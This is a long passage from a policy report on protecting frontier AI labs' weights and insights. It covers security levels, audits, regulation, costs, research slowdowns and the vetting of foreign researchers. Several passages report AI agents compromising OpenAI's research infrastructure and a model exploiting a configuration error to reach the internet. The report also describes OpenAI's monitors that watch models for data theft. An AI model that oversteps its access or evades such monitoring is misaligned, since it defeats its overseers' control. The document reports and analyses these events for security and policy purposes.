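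Compartments are the main defence at the higher levels. A spy who gets a job at the lab should be able to learn about only one area of research. But compartments also make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartments typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry.

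The experts also disagreed about physical protection for insights. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a hostile state. Each group may be judging by the attackers it knows best.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. That could be sensible if the lab mainly fears theft of a finished model that is good at hacking. It makes less sense if the main fear is that China will catch up over several years, since a spy could steal the insights instead.

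### Where the labs stand

Nobody publishes an official list of which labs have reached which level. In the same 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few were perhaps starting on SL4, some were much further behind, and some researchers still had weights on their laptops. The estimate was informal and is now more than 18 months old, but Thiergart works closely with the labs.

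The labs tend to describe their security measures without claiming to meet a RAND level. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its most capable model, including two-person authorisation and limits on outbound data. Its standard covered criminals and many insiders, but not state operations that specifically target the company. It also excluded employees who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, so it was narrower than RAND's SL3.

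Critics later argued that Anthropic wasn't meeting even this standard, because a senior executive at one of its cloud providers could get hold of the weights. The company's defenders replied that it was well protected against the attackers the standard covers, including partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how the cloud providers restrict their own staff.

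Anthropic has tightened its security since then. According to Fortune (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026 and has blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. These changes are substantial, but if the clusters could reach the internet by default until 2026, they were probably well short of SL4. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing at AI companies.

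The Hacktron break-in and the incident with OpenAI's own agents suggest that OpenAI hadn't closed all the gaps that SL2 and SL3 should close, though neither incident is known to have reached its weights. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the leading labs protect their weights at about SL3, with parts of SL3 unfinished and some SL4 measures in place, and that they protect their insights less well.

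#### Ratings of what labs promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to score 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how each company will handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

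Controls against the theft of weights are only one part of the score. The researchers also rated written promises, which can differ from what a company does, so a lab with excellent security would do badly if its document were vague. The ratings are more useful for finding out what a lab can be held to. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about their most important decisions, and that seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

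#### Tests and audits

A penetration test, in which specialists try to break in with the lab's permission, is better evidence because it examines the real system. Its value depends on what the testers are allowed to do. For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside team that has the system's design and code, along with ordinary employees' logins. The team should attack each layer of security separately, and the lab should count the whole test as failed if any layer fails. For SL4, testers also start next to the weights and try to get data out, while software planted there repeatedly tries to connect to the internet.

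If testers try to break in and fail, that is good evidence that a lab is secure against attackers no stronger than they are. A team of ten working for a few months can imitate a criminal gang quite well, but no test can imitate an OC5 operation. A lab's claim to have reached SL5 would therefore have to rest mostly on the design of its system. Government specialists who know how such operations work could make the claim more believable.

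An audit can check things that a test break-in may miss, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether anyone has skipped the approval rules. But there is no settled way to do one, and buyers, investors and regulators can't yet ask for a standard certificate. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important tasks, and specifications for top-level security tests among the ten most cost-effective. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, as the paper discloses.

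Until such a certificate exists, a regulator can learn more from a lab's answers to a few specific questions than from the security level it claims. The lab should be able to say how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can make another, how fast data can leave its systems, and what the last outside team to test its security reached. Counting the copies is part of SL2, so a lab that can't do it hasn't finished that level.

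### What the law requires

The law mostly requires developers to have a security plan and disclose it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. California requires developers to report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it must set a security goal covering at least insiders and attackers without state backing, which is close to SL3, and must report a serious security breach, such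 as the theft of weights, within five days. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary, six companies have agreed to appoint outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these rules explicitly requires SL4 or SL5.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stricter rules, under which developers would secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly and share the details with a government agency. A legal framework proposed by Anthropic (2026) would also count any unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. That would close an important gap in California's law, because a thief who used the weights quietly might never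 cause an injury that anyone could trace to the theft.

### Common failures

A lab can guard its weights well and still neglect its build system, which turns programmers' code into the software that runs on the servers. An attacker who controls the build system can add a back door after two honest employees have approved the code, and the lab's own system may then sign the altered version as safe. The SolarWinds hackers used this kind of attack. RAND also warns about special permissions that let someone make a change without the second approval.

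Suppliers are another weak point. RAND's SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab. The rule covers contractors and cloud companies, including the kind of provider that let intruders into Fireworks AI, and can be hard to enforce.

Extra copies of the weights are also a security risk. A lab may strictly limit access to the model that serves customers while a research team keeps the same weights on a more convenient server. According to RAND, popular tools for debugging and studying models give users full access to the weights, which would break the SL3 rules. If a lab bans these tools without offering a replacement, its researchers have a reason to get around the ban.

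AI assistants can accidentally expose information that a lab restricts to certain employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal a secret method to an employee not cleared to see it. The assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it, and a lab with thousands of agents has to apply those limits automatically.

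Rules that rely on people being careful also tend to fail. RAND gives the example of millions of emails that were meant for the American military's ".mil" addresses but went to ".ml", Mali's domain. Software that blocks a wrong address works better than a reminder to check it. Security rules are hardest to follow during an outage. At SL5, an engineer who could fix the fault by plugging in an unapproved device has to leave the system down, even while customers are complaining.

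## The cost in money and research time

Public prices for the security levels are hard to find, because RAND described the measures without pricing them. The cost figures below come from organisations with similar problems, scaled to the size of a frontier lab, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The evidence on research time is better, because in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their own training partly for security reasons.

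### Money

Banks are a fair guide to the cost of SL2 and SL3, since every kind of thief attacks them. JPMorgan Chase told its shareholders in 2019 that it spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity, about 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that the bank spent more than $1 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its revenue. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the banks' rates, Anthropic would spend $250 million to $500 million a year on security. That is about the price of one large training run, but around 1 per cent of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter.

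At SL4 the largest cost may be lost computing power. In 2024 Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 chip and found that encryption slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent and barely slowed the largest models. But 7 per cent of $40 billion is $2.8 billion, so even a small slowdown could cost a lab more than all its guards and security engineers.

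Encryption can slow training a lot because the chips constantly exchange data. Researchers at the University of Southern California found in 2025 that training on four protected chips took about eight times as long on average, a delay no lab would accept for a frontier model. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between them at nearly full speed. The price of SL4 depends heavily on whether that holds across tens of thousands of chips.

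SL5 adds shielded buildings. Contractors commonly quote $350 to $1,000 a square foot for rooms that meet US standards for handling classified intelligence. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, has about four million square feet, so building all of it to that standard might add $1.4 billion to $4 billion. A campus of that size costs around $50 billion including chips, so the shielding would add roughly 3 to 8 per cent. A lab could spread the expense over about ten years, and it might need to shield only part of the site.

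America's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories already have security similar to SL5. In 2024 the agency that runs them spent about $1 billion of its roughly $24 billion budget on protecting its sites and nearly $600 million on information technology and cybersecurity, together about 6.5 per cent. The same share of Anthropic's $40 billion would be $2.6 billion a year. The comparison is loose, since the agency guards plutonium as well as secrets, and some of its technology budget pays for ordinary computers.

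The table applies these comparisons to a lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing. Each row gives the cost of moving up one level, and the splits of costs between levels are guesses.

| Step | Extra cost per year | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL2 | $50–100 million | The more routine part of a bank's security spending |
| SL2 to SL3 | $200–400 million | The rest of a bank's spending |
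| SL3 to SL4 | $0.5–3 billion | Computing power lost to encryption; isolated machines |
| SL4 to SL5 | $0.5–2 billion | Shielded buildings, guards, couriers, duplicate systems |

Together, the four steps cost between 3 and 14 per cent of what the lab spends on computing. That is a lot of money, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic could probably afford it. The table leaves out research time and any sales the lab loses by keeping its best model on a network that customers can't reach.

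### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage, in which Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

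A day later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a far smaller estimate. In the group's model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

Both figures can be right, because Amodei was counting how late one training run would start, while Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic kept doing research in the meantime. During those six weeks, its researchers can look for better training methods, use the spare chips for experiments and train existing models further, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Lifland estimates that this work makes up for more than nine-tenths of the delay.

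A shorter delay can matter more if it keeps happening. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Each wait interrupts the cycle in which one model helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up. Lifland's group estimated that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

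Postponing one training run to install better security causes a one-time delay, and researchers can work around most of it. A permanent air gap slows every experiment and every model, so its effect is probably closer to that of a waiting period. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how much SL5 would slow research.

It's also unclear how much of the six weeks to attribute to security, since Amodei doesn't divide the time between security and alignment. The staff moves are easier to classify. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects. Their work counts mostly toward safety, whereas the work of the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic began moving to security in April counts toward security.

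Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but that is because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflates this pause with the training delay, which makes security seem to have delayed Anthropic's work more than it did. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that the training delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

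The real cost may even have been close to zero. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and outsiders can't rule that out. If all of Anthropic's computing had stood idle for six weeks, the waste would have been about $4.6 billion, but research continued, so the true figure must be far below that.

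### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that ran code during training, then restored it with tight restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own at the time.

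OpenAI sorts its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the monitored models use $1 billion of computing, OpenAI spends about $200 million more to monitor them. *The Price of Safety Claims* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't convert the 20 per cent into a company-wide figure.

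Most of that 20 per cent is a safety cost. The system looks for data theft by the lab's own models, and it wouldn't detect a spy carrying out a hard drive. OpenAI's security work is more relevant to human thieves, who would face the same barriers as a model. The company isolated risky programs from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back the standing permissions that let staff or software reach sensitive systems. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total and doesn't say how many days of the pause went to each kind of safeguard.

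OpenAI's security restrictions on one model mostly moved research to other models. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and it began requiring Astra to run in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

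This supports Lifland's reasoning, though computing power isn't the same as progress, since researchers who couldn't use Astra may have run experiments they cared less about. Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after imposing the restrictions, going by the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. 刘 reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August the pause would affect more distant releases, so some of the cost may not have appeared yet.

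OpenAI then had to stop again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, in environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If OpenAI could put frontier training behind much stronger barriers in 11 days, parts of SL4 may be quicker to install than people assume. But these barriers were meant to contain a model, and nobody has shown that they would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

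### How isolation slows a researcher down

Using outside software on an isolated network takes constant work. AI researchers use hundreds of free software packages, some of which a single volunteer maintains, and download new ones whenever they need them. Behind an air gap, someone has to check each package, sign it and carry it in, then do the same for every update. The lab could write its own replacements, but they may be less secure than the popular packages because they have had fewer users to find their flaws.

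Approvals slow down work that has to be done in order. If a researcher runs ten one-day experiments, each depending on the one before, the work takes ten days. If each change has to wait 24 hours for approval, as RAND's SL4 requires for software that handles the weights, it takes 20. The researcher can work on something else while waiting, so the lab loses less than half its output, but the most urgent project still takes twice as long. The draft SL5 standard reduces the problem by letting researchers try out unreviewed code away from the weights.

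Splitting up the computers could be worse for training, since the draft confines each weight enclave to one building. The Abilene campus has eight buildings, so a training run confined to one of them could use at most about 150 of the site's 1,200 megawatts. A lab could design a much bigger building from the start, but it couldn't easily raise this limit afterwards.

Compartments cause losses that are harder to see. A team may spend a month on an idea that another team has already tried without success. During the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions. The scientists solved difficult problems quickly, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for the Soviet Union, also learned a great deal that he could pass on.

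Nobody has measured how much these security measures would slow a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States might keep 90 per cent of its speed, but he was arguing about priorities and had no experiment to support the figure. A reasonable guess is that SL3 slows a lab's research by a few per cent, SL4 by perhaps 5 to 15 per cent, and SL5 by 10 to 30 per cent. Over a year, a 10 per cent slowdown puts a lab about five weeks behind, and a 30 per cent slowdown puts it more than three and a half months behind, which is half of America's lead over China. For SL5, the lost time therefore probably matters more than the billions it would cost.

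#### Cheap preparation

Some of this loss comes from doing everything in a hurry. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, suggests preparing for an air gap long before putting it in place. The lab could lay the extra network cables and leave them unplugged. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they use at work and find substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also let engineers try a safer way to use the weights, and improve it in response to their complaints while the old way still works.

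None of this slows anyone down much, and the lab learns which problems to expect. If engineers find the new system unbearable, the lab can fix it during a trial, but in an emergency it will probably have to make them use it anyway.

#### Agents behind the air gap

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay. An isolated network without agents would therefore disrupt research far more in 2026 than in 2024.

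But a frontier lab makes its own agents and can run them inside the network, whereas a bank or a law firm usually can't do this with the best models. The agents could write missing tools, check imported packages for hidden attacks and help researchers who can no longer search the web. At OpenAI, agents have already taken over so much technical support that one team stopped holding office hours.

Over the previous six months, AI agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents do three times as much work as the staff, they also produce a lot of extra code for people to approve. The lab can let agents approve it, which weakens the two-person rule, or make everyone wait for human reviewers. Agents probably recover a good part of the time lost to missing tools and information, but much less of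 the time lost to approvals.

### Less scrutiny from outside

Strict security could slow safety research more than other research. Much safety research consists of testing the newest model in unusual ways, and some involves studying the model's internal workings, which produces large files that a limit on outbound data would block. A lab can partly protect this work by giving it priority. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure environments first.

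Outside evaluators are in a weaker position because they depend on the lab's permission. According to Johnson, people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". Such access is manageable at SL3, since most evaluators can query or fine-tune a model without copying its weights. At SL5 they would need the same vetting as staff and have to work in the shielded building, and they couldn't take their raw data home for colleagues to check. University researchers would probably get no access until the lab released the model.

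A lab could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. It can say that the details are too sensitive to share, and outsiders will find that hard to dispute. The best remedy is probably to give a few independent evaluators clearance to work inside the secure network and the right to publish their conclusions without a lab veto. Any of them might leak, but a dozen evaluators add little risk at a lab with thousands of employees. Without them, SL5 would protect the public from thieves but leave it knowing less about what the lab was building.

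### Who should pay

A lab pays for its own security, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by two percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $3 billion and everyone else $30 billion. The measure is then worth $60 million a year to the lab and $660 million to society, including the lab. A lab that considers only its own losses won't buy it, even though the benefit to society is more than three times the cost. These numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever outsiders would suffer much of the damage.

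Economists would expect labs to underspend for this reason, and the labs' unfinished SL3 measures fit that prediction, but a simpler explanation is that the companies grew faster than their security teams. The prediction is weaker for algorithmic insights, because the lab itself loses much of their value when a competitor gets them. It is strongest for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since the victims might have no connection to the lab.

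A lab that slows down for security may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and its investors may not be patient. According to 刘, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of competition. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Anthropic's delay also shows that a lab will sometimes accept a burden that no law requires. But pressure from recruits works best on practices they can see and like. They can't easily inspect a lab's protection against spies, and may not enjoy working under it.

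Making labs pay for the damage after a theft would help, but probably not enough. Amodei wants to add regulation while keeping liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A victim might never learn that an attacker had used a stolen model, and the harm could exceed the company's assets.

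A legal minimum deals with competition more directly, since every lab then bears a similar cost. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's proposed rules would require much the same of developers. Their support is partly self-interested, because both companies can afford compliance better than a new competitor can, but that doesn't make the idea wrong.

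It seems fair to make the labs pay for SL2 and SL3, because these levels cost around 1 per cent of their computing bills and mostly protect them from ordinary thieves. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it hardly needs a subsidy for login keys. The case for public money is stronger for SL5, which is meant to stop a foreign state's best spies. That is usually a government's job, and taxpayers already pay for it at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The government could contribute vetting, intelligence about attackers and expert testing, which no company can buy, and perhaps part of the cost of the buildings. If it pays, it should also get to check that the protection works.

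### If slower is better

This section treats lost research time as a drawback, but many people who worry about AI would welcome slower research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web reported. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If that is right, a security rule that slows a lab down could be worth having even if nobody ever tries to steal the weights.

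The argument has some merit, but security is a clumsy way to slow AI down. If only one lab adopts strict measures, its competitors keep going and the world gains little time. The restrictions can also hold back the safety research the extra time was meant for. OpenAI's figures show that researchers will move their computing to whatever the rules don't cover. Anyone who wants a slowdown would do better to ask for one directly, through a waiting period or a cap on the computing power labs may use for research.

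Amodei wants to slow AI development but thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. For someone with that view, good security makes a slowdown safer, because a lab that spends three extra months on a model also gives thieves three more months to steal it.

How much lost time matters depends on how fast one believes AI is advancing and, to some extent, on what one believes about China. If Beijing is racing, every month an American lab loses may shorten the lead. If Beijing is a partner and both countries are willing to slow down, a lost month matters much less and might even be useful. In either case, the billions for chips and buildings are spent, and any safety research that the restrictions prevented is lost.

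## The cost in people: foreign researchers

Security rules can also drive researchers out of a lab. Many of the people who build American models are foreign, a large share come from China, and strict rules on staff affect them most. If they leave, the lab loses their work, and some of them may take what they know to a competitor in Beijing.

### How many there are

No lab publishes its employees' nationalities. Most estimates instead use the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treat the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin. The think tank MacroPolo began this count with the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022 in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang carried out the newest count, for 2025, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

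| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Nearly 60% |
| Worked in the US | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Of those educated in China, worked there | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Most of the 2025 figures come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises an article by Ma and reports a sample of 10,280 authors. The 2022 ranges reflect slight differences between MacroPolo's results and those in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which reports the newer study.

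The American share could fall even if no researchers left, because NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and most of the additional authors had studied in China and stayed there. To find out who left, Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 worked for Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. This is a good measure of how well the United States keeps established researchers, but it leaves out students who never came.

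A study by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, covered 356 authors of DeepSeek's papers. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home, but this doesn't show how many US-trained researchers leave in general. People who write papers for DeepSeek mostly live in China, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America. Over half of the 356 had never had an affiliation outside China, so DeepSeek didn't need many returnees to build good models.

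For American labs, the most useful figure is the share of their own researchers who come from China. In 2022, 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma says the share has since risen, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). A rough calculation supports this. In 2025 about 18 per cent of all authors had studied in China and worked abroad. If at least four-fifths of them were in the United States, as in 2022, they made up 40 to 50 per cent of the top researchers there.

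Conference authors include many professors and students, and the labs now publish little of their best work. The figures for the labs are less complete. 凤凰网 cites an Economist analysis that found 15 per cent of the people credited on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggesting that half the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. None of these counts measures citizenship. A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing may have been a US citizen for ten years, so a lab will have fewer Chinese citizens than graduates of Chinese universities.

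### What tighter security does to one of them

When a lab hires a Chinese citizen who earned a doctorate in the United States, its background check can cover American courts, universities and employers, but it will find much less about the researcher's life in China. Chinese privacy law restricts the export of personal records, and investigators who look for them take a risk. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does such checks, and detained five employees. A nervous security officer may treat the gaps in a researcher's file as a bad sign, even though they aren't evidence of wrongdoing.

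The draft SL5 standard requires more of the researcher. Everyone fills in what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", a long questionnaire modelled on the one for government security clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest of its five staff tiers and every 13 months for the highest. From the third tier up, staff also report their foreign contacts. This rule covers the Chinese researcher's weekly call to their parents, while an engineer from Ohio may have nothing to report. From the fourth tier up, staff also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth face restrictions on what they do after leaving. These restrictions may be hard to enforce in California, where most of the labs are, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

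Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may need the government's help. The labs have begun hiring people with experience in this work, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also offers AI companies help with vetting (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*).

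Export law adds a different burden. If a lab shows controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents (green card holders) or refugees, but it does apply to our researcher. Nationals of many friendly countries can see some controlled technology without a licence, but the lab has to apply for one for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the work until it gets an answer. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

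AI makes this rule harder to follow because a model can produce controlled information on request. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may see such information by accident. Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, and excluding some foreign staff from weapons tests while still letting them use the models.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a much broader restriction, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Just Security notes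 that the settlement covered only those two models, so foreign researchers at American labs now have reason to think that a letter from the department could interrupt their work.

Compartmenting projects may do the most lasting damage to a career, because a researcher kept out of the most sensitive ones learns less and has less to show at promotion time. Each security rule may be bearable on its own, but a good researcher has other job offers and may leave because of their combined burden.

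### What the law allows

A lab generally can't legally avoid all this by refusing to employ Chinese people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to choose staff by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship against Americans, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently received green cards. Of the two laws, only Title VII protects people on temporary visas. There are exceptions for jobs that legally require a security clearance and for cases where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

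Export rules usually don't create such an exception. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had mixed its export checks with its hiring paperwork. The company had demanded extra documents, including foreign passports, from green-card holders, whom the export rules treat like Americans. That August the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had turned away refugees and people with asylum and said export law required it. The department dropped the suit in February 2025, so nobody ruled on whether SpaceX had broken the law.

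A lab can therefore keep a Chinese visa-holder away from work for which it can't get a licence, but it can't refuse to hire an American because she grew up in Wuhan. The GM penalty was tiny for a company its size, but private lawsuits and publicity could each cost more.

The law also makes careful vetting harder. California requires an employer that buys an investigative report on someone to explain the inquiry, get written consent and offer the person a copy. Tom Lyons, a counter-espionage specialist quoted by Just Security, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment isn't something to share with a job candidate. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, asked Congress in her 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* to consider removing such barriers so that labs could identify particular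 people who shouldn't see sensitive secrets. She called this "a scalpel" and contrasted it with "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. This would probably catch more spies, but a researcher could lose their job because of an error in findings they can't see. Letting researchers appeal to an independent reviewer with a security clearance would reduce that risk with little downside.

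### What happened under the China Initiative

The best evidence on how Chinese researchers react to suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated main aim was to stop economic espionage, but many of the professors it charged were accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants, and several of those cases collapsed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. MIT Technology Review's 2021 investigation found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

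In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 universities. About 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt that the government was racially profiling them, against 9 per cent of the others. Half of those of Chinese descent were considerably afraid of government surveillance, against 12 per cent of the others. The comparison shows that the fear wasn't just a general mood among scientists.

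The second survey, which Yu Xie and colleagues reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), covered 1,304 Chinese American faculty members between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72 per cent didn't feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to do research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Participation was voluntary, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Nobody had asked the same questions before the Initiative began in 2018, so the survey can't show how much of the fear it caused.

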